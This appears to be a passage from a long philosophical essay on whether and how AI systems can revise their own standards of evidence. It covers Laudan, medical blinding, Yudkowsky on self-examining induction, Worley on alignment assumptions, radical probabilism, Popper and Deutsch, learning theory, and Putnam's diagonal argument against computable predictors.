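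Freedman raises a deeper problem with Laudan's model, which includes the rule that people should abandon unachievable aims. If this rule is permanent, at least one standard is exempt from revision, and Laudan cannot justify the exemption by studying science, because what scientists have done so far cannot establish that the rule will always hold. If the rule can change, two scientific communities might judge their aims by different rules, with no further rule to decide between them. Freedman accepts this second possibility and calls it a kind of relativism, but she argues that it is compatible with rationality because each community can still criticise its own practices by the standards it has. On this view, two AI systems that start with different standards might both revise them carefully and still never agree.

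### Blinding and randomisation

Medicine is a clear case of people changing a standard of evidence because of what they had learned. For most of medicine's history, doctors judged a treatment largely by whether patients got better after it. One problem with this rule is that patients who expect to improve often feel better whatever the treatment does.

In 1784, a French royal commission whose members included Benjamin Franklin and the chemist Antoine Lavoisier investigated the claim that practitioners could cure people by directing an invisible fluid called animal magnetism. The commissioners found that blindfolded people reacted when they believed someone was magnetising them, but not when someone did so without their knowledge. The reactions were real, but they were not evidence of a fluid. Modern blinding applies this lesson by requiring that neither the patients nor, where possible, the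 people assessing them know who received the treatment.

Doctors may also give a new treatment to the patients most likely to recover anyway. Suppose a drug has no effect, and 70% of mild cases but only 30% of severe cases recover on their own. If doctors give the drug to 80 mild and 20 severe cases, and withhold it from 20 mild and 80 severe cases, then 62% of the treated patients will recover, compared with 38% of the others. Collecting more patients in the same way would make the evidence for the useless drug look stronger.

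Some early trials tried to avoid this by treating every second patient. But a doctor who knew that the next patient would get the new drug could decide whom to enrol next. In a British trial of the antibiotic streptomycin for tuberculosis, published in 1948, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill assigned patients with random numbers and kept the assignments in sealed envelopes. Worrall (2007) quotes advocates of evidence-based medicine who recalled that the randomised trial was still "an oddity" in 1960, but that later virtually no drug could enter clinical practice without one.

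People had to change the rule they used to judge treatments after learning new facts about patients and doctors. A defender of fixed standards could say that nothing fundamental changed, because doctors had always wanted to rule out other explanations for a recovery and had just learned that expectation and selection were two of them. That is partly right, but the general principle didn't tell anyone to use blindfolds or sealed envelopes, and a system with the old rule built in would have gone on approving useless drugs.

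### Hypotheses about things nobody can observe

Another case concerns which hypotheses scientists were willing to consider. The method of hypothesis allows a scientist to propose something nobody can observe, such as a tiny particle, and then check whether its consequences match what people observe. Inductivists thought scientists should instead stay close to generalisations from observation. The usual story is that the method of hypothesis gradually replaced inductivism as philosophers came to see inductivism's limits.

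In *Changing Fortunes of the Method of Hypothesis*, Lugg (1984) reviews a book in which Laudan disputes this story. In Laudan's account, the method flourished in the seventeenth century, when many scientists explained nature in terms of tiny particles. It declined in the first half of the eighteenth century, as Newton's ideas spread and inductivism became the respectable view. It revived later in the century and was well established by the nineteenth.

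The revival began with theories that broke the accepted rule. Georges-Louis Le Sage explained gravity by streams of unseen particles that push bodies together, and David Hartley explained sensation by tiny vibrations in the nerves. Neither man could have reached his theory by generalising from observations, so each had to give up his theory or defend a different method, and both defended the method of hypothesis. If Laudan is right, scientists changed their minds about methods mainly because they had changed their minds about theories of this kind, not because philosophers had found a better argument.

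Neither theory has survived, but the method they helped revive later proved useful in studying atoms and genes. An AI system that could only generalise over observed quantities would, like the strict inductivists, be unable to consider hypotheses about unobserved entities, however much data it had. It would have to change its rule about which hypotheses to consider. Solomonoff induction would not need this change, because its mixture already includes programs that describe unseen particles, but it is uncomputable.

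Lugg doubts that the history was so simple. Several important eighteenth-century scientists, including Buffon and Scheele, speculated as boldly as most of their successors, while Koch and Pasteur did narrowly empirical work in the nineteenth century. Perhaps scientists' statements about method changed more than their practice. The case is therefore better evidence that scientists can change their official standards than that they changed the ones they used. It also suggests that revision need not be steady progress, since on Laudan's account scientists gave up a useful method for decades before returning to it.

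### An inductive system examines its own induction

A program that rewrites its own code may have only its own reasoning to guide it, whereas scientists who revise a method can learn from colleagues who use a different one. Yudkowsky discussed this problem in two posts in July 2008, *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* and *My Kind of Reflection*. The second describes an AI system that reasons inductively and is considering changing the part of itself that does induction.

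Yudkowsky thinks the system should treat the choice between its present code and new code like any other hard question. It can look at how well its present code has predicted, estimate how well the new code would have done on the same data, and ask whether the new code seems suited to the world. It should use everything it knows, including induction. If it set induction aside to be impartial, it could infer nothing about the future from either version's past performance, and it would have no basis for choosing.

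The alternating draws that Laplace's rule failed to predict show how this could work. Suppose the system has seen 100 balls that alternate between white and black. After every odd-numbered draw, Laplace's rule slightly favours the colour just drawn, and it is wrong all 50 times. After every even-numbered draw, it favours neither colour. A rival rule that always predicts a switch has been right 99 times out of 99. The system can apply Laplace's rule to these track records, counting successes and failures instead of white and black balls. It then gives the old rule a probability of 1/52 of being right the next time it favours a colour, and the rival a probability of 100/101 of being right about the next ball. The system can therefore use Laplace's rule to conclude that it should stop predicting the draws that way.

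After making such a change, the system can use the improved principles to re-examine its others. Yudkowsky considers this quite different from finding an assumption one cannot justify and refusing to examine it further. He holds that everything needs justification, including the principles people use to criticise their principles. Popper's student William Bartley had also argued that every position should be open to criticism, but Yudkowsky keeps induction as a tool for criticism.

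### The counter-inductive reasoner

This is still rule-circular, because the system uses induction to decide whether to trust induction. Bayes' rule doesn't remove the difficulty. Yudkowsky gives the example of an urn from which someone has drawn three red balls and six white ones. If every proportion of red was equally likely at the start, the probability that the next ball is red is 4/11. If the urn started with ten balls of each colour and nobody puts any back, the probability is 7/11, because seven of the remaining eleven balls are red. Both answers use Bayes' rule correctly, but seeing white is a reason to expect more white under the first assumption and less under the second.

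A counter-inductive reasoner expects anything that has happened often to be less likely in future. After ten sunrises in a row, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 11/12 that the sun will rise again. The counter-inductive rule swaps the counts of successes and failures and gives 1/12.

The track records look decisive, but they do not settle which rule is better, because each reasoner has to interpret them with its own rule. On the first morning both rules give one half, so neither makes a definite prediction. Over the next nine mornings, the inductive rule is right every time and the counter-inductive rule is wrong every time. The inductive reasoner takes its nine successes as a reason for confidence and gives its next prediction a 10/11 probability of being right. The counter-inductive reasoner takes its nine failures as a sign that it will probably be right next time, and also arrives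 at 10/11. When Yudkowsky imagines asking such beings why they keep using a rule that never works, they answer, "Because it's never worked for us before!" Each reasoner gives the other's next prediction a probability of only 1/11.

The inductive reasoner will reject its rule if the rule keeps failing, as Laplace's rule did with the alternating balls, whereas the counter-inductive reasoner will reject its rule only if the rule starts to succeed. This difference is a good reason to prefer induction for anyone who thinks that past success is a guide to future success, but the counter-inductive reasoner denies this.

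Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could justify induction to a listener who starts with no rules of reasoning, just as nobody could explain an argument to a rock. When people keep asking him why he believes what he believes, his justifications eventually become circular. He predicts that the future will resemble the past because such predictions have usually worked, and he can see why they would work in a simple universe.

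He denies that all loops are equally bad. Suppose two statements are written on a sheet of paper: everything on the sheet is true, and a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The statements support each other, but there is no plausible account of how the writing could have come to match the atom's real mass. There is such an account for human reasoning, because natural selection would have quickly eliminated creatures that expected the opposite of whatever usually happened. So when people examine the origin of their own reasoning, they find some grounds for trusting it. They also find specific grounds for doubt, since their brains evolved for life on the savanna and not for mathematics.

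This account relies on biology, and therefore on induction, so it cannot help anyone who doesn't already reason inductively. Yudkowsky accepts this, and also accepts that most minds made at random and left to reach agreement with themselves would be wrong. He therefore concedes that self-examination improves a reasoner only if it starts out good enough to recognise an improvement.

A reasoner can correct bad standards at one level if it has better ones at another level to judge them by. If it applies Bayes' rule to the choice between the inductive and counter-inductive rules, it can come to favor induction even after giving it only a small initial chance, as with the near-certain believer in coin flips. The ten sunrises had a combined probability of 1/11 under the inductive rule and about one in 40 million under the counter-inductive rule, so ten mornings would outweigh initial odds of a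 million to one against induction. But a reasoner who was also counter-inductive about the choice between rules would treat the same record as a reason to keep the counter-inductive rule.

An AI system's starting standards come from its designers and its training, so it cannot appeal to millions of years of evolution to justify them. Training that rewards accurate prediction would quickly remove a general preference for whatever has failed. It would do much less to remove a fault that doesn't reduce accuracy on the training data and matters only later, and the system might miss such a fault even in an honest self-examination.

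### Choosing assumptions by the cost of being wrong

Even if no argument can justify a starting point from nothing, designers still have to choose one. Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, suggests a practical way to make that choice for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with broad abilities that match or exceed a person's. Alignment is the problem of making such a system act in line with human interests.

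Worley thinks the regress of justification probably has no complete solution. AI builders therefore have to adopt some assumptions that they cannot show to be likely, and they should keep these few. He proposes choosing the assumptions by considering what would happen if they were false.

He distinguishes two errors that builders could make. They might reject a design that would have worked, which would delay the benefits of AGI, or accept one that doesn't work, which he thinks could be catastrophic. So they should prefer assumptions that make the second error less likely, even if this makes the first more likely.

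One of Worley's examples is whether there are moral facts. Builders might assume that there are and rely on the system to discover them when human values conflict. If there are none, the system might mistake arbitrary principles for facts and impose them. A system that suspends judgment instead can still change its mind if it learns more. Worley therefore recommends suspending judgment. In this example, the safer assumption also leaves the most room for later correction.

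Worley's other example is less straightforward. Builders might assume that an AGI will have a mind and try to align it partly by engaging with its understanding of the world, or they might assume that it won't and work only on its code and behaviour. Worley recommends the first assumption, even though the second seems safer because methods limited to code and behaviour don't depend on the AGI having a mind. He thinks those methods are unlikely to succeed. Early attempts to program intelligence by hand proved too complex, and a system trained to score well on a measure of good behaviour tends to drift away from what the measure was meant to capture.

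These are ordinary inductive arguments from past experience. To judge which assumption is less risky, builders need epistemic standards for estimating how likely various designs are to fail. Worley's method is a sensible way of limiting the damage from a wrong assumption, but it works only for people who already trust much of their own reasoning.

### Radical probabilism

Updating by Bayes' rule, which philosophers call conditioning, is itself a fixed standard for changing beliefs. The reasoner must become certain of the evidence and can never take that certainty back, because conditioning cannot change a probability of 1 or 0. If a laboratory system conditions on the claim that a sample tested positive, it cannot later conclude that someone switched the labels.

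The usual answer is that the system should have conditioned on a safer claim, such as that the screen displayed the word "positive". The philosopher Richard Jeffrey doubted that a safer claim is always available. In one of his examples, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. Before looking, the person gives probabilities of 0.30 to green, 0.30 to blue and 0.40 to violet. After a glimpse, these become 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The person has learned something from the look of the cloth, but may be unable to state any proposition that they now know for certain.

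Jeffrey proposed a rule for carrying such a change through to other beliefs:

new P(A) = Σ P(A | colour) × new P(colour)

Suppose the probability that the shop will sell the cloth tomorrow is 0.4 if the cloth is green or blue and 0.8 if it is violet. Before the glimpse, the probability of a sale is 0.56. Afterwards it is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.42. Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which one of the colours gets a probability of 1.

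Jeffrey's formula assumes that the glimpse changes the probabilities of the colours but not the chance of a sale given each colour. He did not think that every rational change of belief had to meet this condition. He called his wider view radical probabilism, because it allows knowledge to rest on probabilities without a foundation of certainties.

Abram Demski, who studies the theory of rational agents, defended this view in his 2020 post *Radical Probabilism*. According to a well-known argument for conditioning, a bookmaker could exploit anyone who plans to update in any other way, with a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Demski points out that the bookmaker needs to know the person's updating rule in advance. Someone who changes their mind after further thought, in a way nobody could have predicted, cannot be exploited this way.

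A weaker requirement remains, which is that a reasoner's probability for a claim today must equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have tomorrow. Suppose a reasoner gives a claim a probability of 0.5 today but fully expects to give it 0.7 tomorrow. A bookmaker could pay the reasoner 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true, then sell the bet back the next day for 70 cents. The bookmaker would make 20 cents whether or not the claim was true. A reasoner at 0.5 who is equally likely to end up at 0.7 or 0.3 meets the requirement. The requirement limits changes that the reasoner can foresee, but it does not specify what has to cause a change.

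Radical probabilism gives a system more ways to revise its standards than strict conditioning does. The system might find a mistake in a proof it had relied on, or realise that none of its hypotheses is any good and think of a new one. Neither event need involve a new observation, and the system may have had no prior probability for the new hypothesis. Strict conditioning does not allow these changes, but radical probabilism does, as long as the system's probabilities remain consistent with one another under the axioms of probability.

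The extra freedom makes it harder to say which changes are improvements. A reasoner's probabilities might shift because of careful thought or a blow to the head, and both shifts could meet the requirement about averages if the reasoner could foresee neither. For Demski, the difference depends on whether the reasoner trusts the process that produces its later beliefs. If it does, it can defer to them much as it would to an expert's forecast. There are now some formal results on the separate problem of when a system can rightly trust its later self.

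Defenders of conditioning can also describe the candlelight example in their own terms. They can add a proposition for each way the cloth might look, give each a probability in advance, and let the reasoner condition on whichever turns out to be true. This works mathematically, but someone would have to list every possible glimpse and every possible afterthought before the system started to learn, and radical probabilists do not believe any real designer could finish the list.

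## The case against building on induction at all

A system that revises its own inductive rules still learns by induction. Critical rationalists think nobody has ever learned anything that way. In their view, people learn by guessing, looking for mistakes in their guesses and guessing again, and the observations that seem to support a theory are only ones that don't refute it. If they are right, a method of prediction is the wrong starting point for designing an AI system.

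### Popper's argument

Popper agreed with Hume that no number of observations can establish a universal claim. In *Machine Guessing*, the critical rationalist David Miller (2011) explains that, for Popper, a universal hypothesis has to come first, as a guess, because nobody can derive it from reports of experience. We can then use experience to rule it out, with only deduction. If all swans are white, the next swan will be white, so a black swan shows that not all swans are white. Popper accepted that the report of a black swan may be mistaken, as Quine would point out, and he treated the reports scientists rely on as conjectures too.

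Popper also rejected Hume's view that people form expectations through repetition. No two events are exactly alike, so a learner needs some idea of which similarities matter before one event can count as a repetition of another. A rat that presses a lever and gets food could generalise to that lever, to all levers, to pressing things in the morning or to standing in the left-hand corner. Miller concludes that animals may inherit a general expectation that there are regularities but often have to guess which ones. Later experience can show that a guess was wrong but does not supply a better one.

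A defender of induction can reply that learning programs already work by conjecture and refutation, since a hypothesis space is a set of conjectures. In Solomonoff induction, a program that predicts a 1 with certainty loses all its weight if the next bit is 0, which is a refutation in Popper's sense. Miller could accept much of this. He holds that supposedly inductive inference is either guesswork or the use of procedures that people have guessed will suit the task. He therefore considers machine learning impressive engineering that does not solve Hume's problem.

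The remaining dispute is about the hypotheses that survive. Solomonoff induction gives each a probability and favours short programs. Popper also preferred simple theories, but only because they rule out more and are easier to refute. He did not think surviving tests made a theory probable.

### Bartley and criticism without justification

Someone might still ask why anyone should listen to criticism. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper conceded that arguments persuade only people who already take arguments seriously, so rationalism rests on a kind of faith. His student Bartley thought this conceded too much, because anyone with a dogma could claim the same right to start from faith. In *The Retreat to Commitment* (1962), Bartley described a rationalist who doesn't try to justify any position but holds them all open to criticism, including rationalism itself.

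The regress of justification then never begins. A critic who objects that a bridge design ignores the wind doesn't need a foundation for beliefs about wind, as long as the critic is willing to have them challenged too. Miller (2007), in *Overcoming the Justificationist Addiction*, describes this as replacing the insoluble problem of what our theories are based on with the soluble problem of how to expose their faults.

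But criticism needs some logic. A black swan counts against the generalisation that all swans are white only if a false conclusion counts against the premises that imply it. Bartley accepted this, and disagreed with Quine about how far people could revise logic. He argued that criticism could never lead anyone to give up this part of logic, because criticism depends on it. A system built on his principle might therefore have at least one standard that it could never revise while it still criticised anything.

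### Deutsch on extrapolation and explanation

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, applied Popper's argument to AI in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and in the essay "Creative Blocks" (2012). He thinks a program built to extrapolate from experience cannot create new explanations, however much experience it has.

One of Deutsch's examples is the year on a calendar. Before 2000, he had seen thousands of dates, and all of them began with 19. After 10,000 such dates, Laplace's rule gives a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that the next one will begin differently. Yet Deutsch was not surprised when the year 2000 arrived, because he understood how calendars work.

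One critic replied online that only a naive method would look at those dates in isolation. A learner that had also seen mileage counters, old documents and people preparing for the new millennium could have predicted the change. That seems right, and it weakens the example. Another reader defended Deutsch, pointing out that more data helps only if it bears on what is about to change. For example, checking the calendar every second instead of every day reveals nothing more about the year 2000.

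Deutsch also thinks that a correct prediction is not an explanation. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he imagined an oracle that could predict the result of any experiment but explain nothing. Engineers who asked it about a new spaceship might learn that the ship would explode on take-off, but not why or what to change. *Dissolving the Problem of Induction* quotes his complaint that inductivists treat a generalised prediction as "tantamount to a new theory".

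Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues that updating by Bayes' rule can adjust existing guesses or choose among them, but cannot produce new ones. *misc raw responses to a tract of Critical Rationalism* replies that Solomonoff induction answers many of his objections. Solomonoff's mixture already includes every computable hypothesis, so none has to be invented. But a program that people can run has to get its hypotheses from somewhere, so Deutsch's argument is more of a problem for real systems than for the ideal one.

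Deutsch's account of human origins makes his conclusion about AI harder to defend. He argues that the benefits of innovation cannot explain why early humans evolved intelligence, since they hardly innovated for hundreds of thousands of years. He thinks evolution instead favoured people who could copy complex behaviour, such as making a fire, which required guessing what the other person was trying to achieve. On this account, selection for imitation produced people who could explain things. Language models also learn largely by imitating people, so Deutsch needs a further reason to think the same can't happen to them. He could say that they copy without understanding, as he thinks apes do. But he also holds that such copying works only for fairly simple behaviour, so this answer becomes less convincing as models imitate more complicated work.

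### The objection to rulebooks

Some of Popper's followers object to building any rules for sorting good ideas from bad into an AI. In an online debate with readers of Yudkowsky, one Popperian called such rulebooks an authoritarian and foundationalist mistake, left over from the search for a source of justification. On this view, no algorithm leads automatically to rational beliefs, and an AI would avoid some human mistakes but make new ones, as children would if they had to form their own culture on a desert island.

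Another participant answered that advice about how to think should be precise enough for a program to follow. The critic then sketched a design in which one part generates conjectures, another generates criticisms and a third evaluates the criticisms. The system would make new conjectures by making small random changes to old ones. It could use criticisms to filter what it considers, as long as it could also change the filters or switch them off.

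The part that evaluates criticisms seems hard to distinguish from a rulebook. If its rules never change, the objection applies to the critic's own design. If they can change, the design is a kind of revisable system, and a bad evaluator might approve bad changes to itself.

The critic thought this didn't matter much in the long run, because a mind that can create any kind of knowledge can correct its built-in biases. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence* also concludes that an AI could become smarter only as people do, by guessing and correcting errors, and would never have more potential to create knowledge than people have. But a mind that can adopt a better standard may still not adopt it. Yudkowsky's counter-inductive reasoner could adopt induction, but every failure makes it more confident in its old rule.

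### Negarestani on prediction and compression

The philosopher Reza Negarestani also rejects purely inductive models of intelligence, but he thinks purely deductive ones fail too. He criticises people who equate intelligence with prediction, and prediction with compression (describing data in fewer bits). Prediction and compression are closely related. For example, a short program that prints a million alternating bits also predicts the next one.

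It is hard to tell which patterns will continue. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with an invented word, "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and someone first examines it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald found to be green so far is also grue. The same observations therefore fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which predict different colors for emeralds first examined from 2050 onward. Goodman pointed out that which word seems simpler depends on the words people start with. People who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart, "bleen", would need to mention a date to define "green".

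Negarestani, drawing on Sterkenburg's work, argues that advocates of compression reason circularly when they favor the hypothesis with the shortest program, because the proof that such predictors are reliable already assumes that the data come from a computable source. He accepts that simplicity is a useful tool for people who understand the subject they are applying it to, but denies that it is a general sign of truth, because a false theory can be simpler than the true one. An intelligent system would have to judge when to compress, and he thinks this requires concepts and kinds of reasoning other than induction.

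Negarestani is right about the assumption, but his own proposal is less convincing. Solomonoff's mixture already contains programs that reason deductively, so its defenders can say it includes the other kinds of reasoning. Adding them also wouldn't remove Hume's problem, since the system would still have to decide what colour to expect after 2050.

### Choosing a theory to act on

Negarestani points out that Goodman's puzzle is a problem for Popper too, because both hypotheses about emeralds have survived the same tests. The problem is most pressing when someone has to act. Suppose one theory of aerodynamics predicts that planes will keep flying as they do now, and a rival theory predicts that wings will stop producing lift tomorrow. No past flight refutes either theory. Most people would say that a traveller can board tomorrow's flight because the first theory is far more probable, but Popper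 cannot give this reason.

Popper advised acting on the theory that has best withstood criticism, but he admitted, in a passage that Miller quotes, that "there can be no good reasons" for expecting the choice to succeed. Deutsch would add that the rival theory that wings will fail tomorrow is a bad explanation, because it doesn't explain why they should fail then and not next week. That criticism is fair, but it helps the traveller only if theories with this fault are also less likely to predict correctly, and a Popperian cannot use past experience as evidence that they are.

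Miller replies that being rational is not the same as having a justification. This is consistent, but it gives the traveller no reason to expect a safe landing. In *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism* (2014), which deals partly with decision making, Miller admits that in some areas critical rationalists still have no account as clear as their answer to the problem of induction.

### Asking how reliable a method is

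The philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni approach induction by asking how reliable particular methods are. Their proposal draws on statistical learning theory, and Harman, Kulkarni and colleagues (2009) debate it in *Special Issue III* of the journal *Abstracta*. In the theory's simplest case, a program receives examples, such as images of handwritten digits, along with the correct answers, and picks from a set of rules the one that makes the fewest mistakes on them.

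If the set contains N rules, a textbook result gives a number of independent examples, n, that is large enough for every rule's error rate on the examples to be within ε of its true error rate, with probability at least 1 − δ:

n ≥ ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

With 1,000 rules, about 2,450 examples are enough to be 99% sure that every estimate is within 5 percentage points. With a million rules, about 3,830 are enough.

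For infinite sets of rules, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a different measure of size, the VC dimension. It is the largest number of cases that can be chosen so that every possible combination of answers fits some rule in the set. For example, rules that diagnose an illness in everyone above some temperature have a VC dimension of 1. They can fit either diagnosis for a single patient, but if one patient is at 37 degrees and another at 39, no such rule can diagnose only the cooler one. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that this kind of guarantee, in which a fixed number of examples is enough whatever the source of the data, is possible only if the VC dimension is finite.

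If a set of rules can fit any answers, no data can count against it, and a good fit gives the learner no evidence about new cases. This is close to Popper's demand that theories be falsifiable. The no-free-lunch theorems are related, and show that learning requires assumptions. Harman and Kulkarni note that Popper's measure of simplicity differs slightly from the VC dimension, which they consider more useful.

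The guarantee has two limits. The best rule in the set may still be a poor one, and new cases must come from the same source as the old. The statistician Glenn Shafer, a contributor to the symposium, recalls that Leibniz raised the second in 1703. When Jacob Bernoulli proposed to estimate people's chances of survival from past deaths, Leibniz answered that new diseases might appear. Harman and Kulkarni reply that the theory works well enough if conditions change slowly, and they do not offer it as a general account of science. A Popperian can call both the set of rules and the assumption of stable conditions conjectures. But if those conjectures are true, a designer can use the theory, unlike Popper's account, to determine how far to rely on a method.

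### Language models and the claim about explanation

Deutsch has applied his view to language models with little change. The Spectator Australia quotes him saying that AI researchers are nowhere near AGI and that existing language models are not the way to achieve it. One of the points from a talk listed in Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* is that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. If so, no ordinary improvement in AI systems could count against his view.

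Deutsch has, however, accepted one test. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him to suppose that a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing. He considers the choice of problem important because he thinks human thought is mainly about choosing motivations, not carrying them out.

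This makes the claim refutable, but only by an extraordinary achievement. A model could fail Altman's test and still have created many smaller explanations. Researchers would learn more by giving a system a modest unsolved puzzle, searching its training data for its answer, and asking specialists whether that answer explains anything new. AI systems have produced new results in mathematics and science, but a result can be new without containing a new explanation, so people would have to examine each case. Until critical rationalists say which smaller achievements would count, they have mostly restated their claim about language models rather than tested it.

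Miller's claim is different because it concerns logic, not what machines can do. If a machine made a great discovery, he could say that it had guessed well.

### What a designer would build differently

In simple cases, a Popperian system and one that revises its own induction might behave alike. Both would drop Laplace's rule for the alternating balls, Yudkowsky's system because a rival has a better record and the Popperian one because the draws count against the rule's assumptions. The Popperian system would keep the rival because no draw had refuted it. The systems differ when two rivals both survive. Yudkowsky's system can weigh their track records and prior probabilities, while the Popperian one has to look for a test that separates them or a fault in one of the explanations.

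POPPER only partly follows Karl Popper. A critical rationalist would keep its search for refutations and remove its threshold for acceptance. The claim about ZAP70 would still be a conjecture after the fourth experiment, and the agents would then propose explanations for the gene's effect and try to refute them. But the researchers would lose their limit on the rate of false acceptances.

Deutsch would change much more, because he wants designers to stop setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it. Chess programs improved because programmers confined the programs' search more and more tightly to moves likely to win. But an AGI should be able to decide mid-game to play for the most interesting position, or to invent a new game. It would treat its objectives, like its theories, as ideas to criticise and replace.

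People who favour revisable standards could still train a system on a score and let human overseers correct it. Deutsch compares making an AGI to raising a child, and accepts that nobody could prove in advance what it would never think. He does not say how a program could produce good conjectures. A designer who followed his advice would also have to give up the usual way of testing whether a change had improved the program.

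## What a fixed inductive method provably cannot learn

Putnam proved that no program can learn every pattern that programs can produce, even if induction is a good way to learn. This objection to fixed methods is narrower than that of critical rationalists, who deny that anyone learns by induction.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam aimed his argument at Carnap's inductive logic, and Sterkenburg restates it as a conflict between two requirements. An ideal inductive method should eventually pick up any computable pattern in the data, meaning that the probability it gives to the correct next bit approaches 1. It should also be computable, since otherwise nobody could follow it.

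Take any program that reads the bits so far and returns a probability for the next one. We can build a sequence that defeats it by running the program before each bit and then writing down whichever bit it gave the lower probability. If it gives both bits one half, we write 0. For Laplace's rule, the first six steps are:

| Bits so far | Probability that the next bit is 0 | Bit we write |
|---|---|---|
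| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 3/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 01010 | 4/7 | 1 |

This is the alternating pattern that Laplace's rule failed to learn from the urn. A designer might try to repair the rule by splitting the initial weight equally between it and a program that predicts 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on with certainty. The repaired predictor gives a probability of 0.75 to the first bit being 0, so the new sequence starts with 1. That refutes the alternating program and leaves only Laplace's rule. The sequence continues 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, and the predictor again never gives the correct next bit a probability above 0.5. The designer can add a program for this sequence too, but the same construction will then produce another sequence that the new predictor fails to learn.

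Each of these sequences can be computed by a program that consists of the predictor's code and a few lines that run it and write down the less probable bit. So a predictor 1,000 bits long fails on a sequence whose program is only slightly longer than 1,000 bits. The predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above one half, so after a million bits of data its log loss is at least a million bits. The program that generates the sequence would have predicted all of it with no loss.

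Putnam showed that every computable method misses some pattern that another computable method would learn. He did not find a pattern that no method can learn, since any one of these sequences is easy for a predictor that includes the program that generates it.

Natural events don't depend on our predictions, so most of the sequences that a sophisticated predictor misses may never turn up. But alternation is an ordinary pattern, and an opponent with a copy of an AI system's code could run Putnam's construction on purpose.

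### Why Solomonoff induction escapes

Solomonoff's mixture learns every computable pattern, so it cannot be computable. Calculating it would require each program's answer, but some programs run forever without giving one, and no general procedure can identify them all. Nor can any program list exactly the predictors that always return an answer. If one could, a designer could compute the mixture over that list, and Putnam's construction would then produce a computable sequence that the mixture could not learn, even though it would have to learn every such sequence.

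Solomonoff and the mathematician Leonid Levin dealt with this by keeping every program in the mixture and adding its contribution if and when it arrives. The estimated weight of a sequence can then only rise toward its true value. But a prediction is a ratio of two such weights, and a ratio of two rising numbers can move either way. Suppose the estimated weight of the data so far is 0.05, and the estimated weight of the data followed by a 1 is 0.02. The predicted probability of a 1 is 0.4. If the first estimate rises to 0.08, the prediction falls to 0.25, and if the second then rises to 0.06, the prediction rises to 0.75. The predictions converge, but there is no general way to tell how close they are to their limit.

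Sterkenburg gives a second diagonal argument to show that nothing better is possible. Suppose we could at least approximate the predictions from below, as we can the weights. We could then write 1s until the estimated probability of another 1 passed one half, write a 0, and go back to writing 1s. If the predictor learns every computable pattern, the estimate will eventually pass one half in each run of 1s, so we will always reach the next 0. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor assigns a 1 a probability above one half before each of infinitely many 0s. A more powerful kind of computer does not help, because the same two arguments apply to the predictors it could run.

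Anyone who wants a prediction therefore has to decide when to stop waiting for a better estimate. If a program makes that decision, the whole system is a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it.

### Approximations that never agree

Sterkenburg describes a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth raised in 2023, that advocates of Solomonoff induction cannot give both of their replies to its two best-known problems at once. The first problem is that the choice of programming language is arbitrary, and they reply that the different priors converge given enough data. The second is that nobody can compute the prior, and they reply that a system can use an approximation.

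A computable approximation gives its own Putnam sequence a probability of zero, because each further bit at least halves the probability. A different approximation may give the same sequence a positive probability. The two then disagree about what is possible, and their probabilities need not converge even when both are given the same data.

Laplace's rule and its repaired version show how this can happen. After the bits 0, 1, 0, 1, the repaired predictor gives a probability of about 0.98 that the next bit is 0, while Laplace's rule gives 0.5. If the bits keep alternating, the repaired predictor approaches certainty about each next bit, and Laplace's rule stays near one half forever. The repaired predictor initially gives the alternating sequence a probability of one half, so it gives at least that probability to a permanent disagreement with Laplace's rule.

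Laplace's rule counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, even if it does not seem a serious one. Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts, given a suitable programming language and limit on computing time. The designer just has to choose a language in which that predictor is the only program to finish within the limit.

A designer could accept only approximations that agree on which events have zero probability, including events that cover many sequences, such as "half of the bits will be 1s in the long run". Their predictions would converge, at least with probability 1 by their own estimates, but they would all give zero probability to some of the same computable sequences. Solomonoff's prior was supposed to avoid that kind of assumption about the world. Alternatively, the designer could say that the system's real prior is Solomonoff's and that the approximation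 is only a tool for calculating with it. But it is hard to see what would make this true if everything the machine does depends on the approximation.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems give a related result that doesn't involve computability, but people often quote them without their conditions. One version compares learners by their average performance over all possible worlds, counting each world equally. Suppose a learner has seen 10 bits and has to guess the next 10. Averaged equally over the 1,024 possible continuations, every guessing rule gets 5 bits right, whether it is inductive or counter-inductive.

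However, counting all continuations equally amounts to assuming that the bits are fair coin flips. The theorem gives no reason to think that the two rules do equally well in a world with patterns.

A standard textbook version of the no-free-lunch theorem gives a worst case for each learner, not an average over worlds. The learner has to sort cases into two classes after seeing examples of fewer than half of the possible cases. For every learner, there is a source of examples that some rule classifies without error, but on which the learner has at least a 1 in 7 chance of ending up with an error rate of 1 in 8 or more. This holds only if any assignment of cases to classes is possible. A designer can get a guarantee by restricting the learner to a set of rules with a small VC dimension, but only by assuming that the set contains a good rule.

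Sterkenburg notes that the exact result depends on the learning problem and the criterion for success, and that a weak enough criterion does allow a free lunch. Solomonoff induction's log-loss guarantee is an example, because it ensures only that the mixture will predict almost as well as the best program, which may itself predict badly.

Putnam's result differs from both versions. He considers only computable sequences, he doesn't average over them, and the failure he describes goes on forever.

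### Is a universal prior possible?

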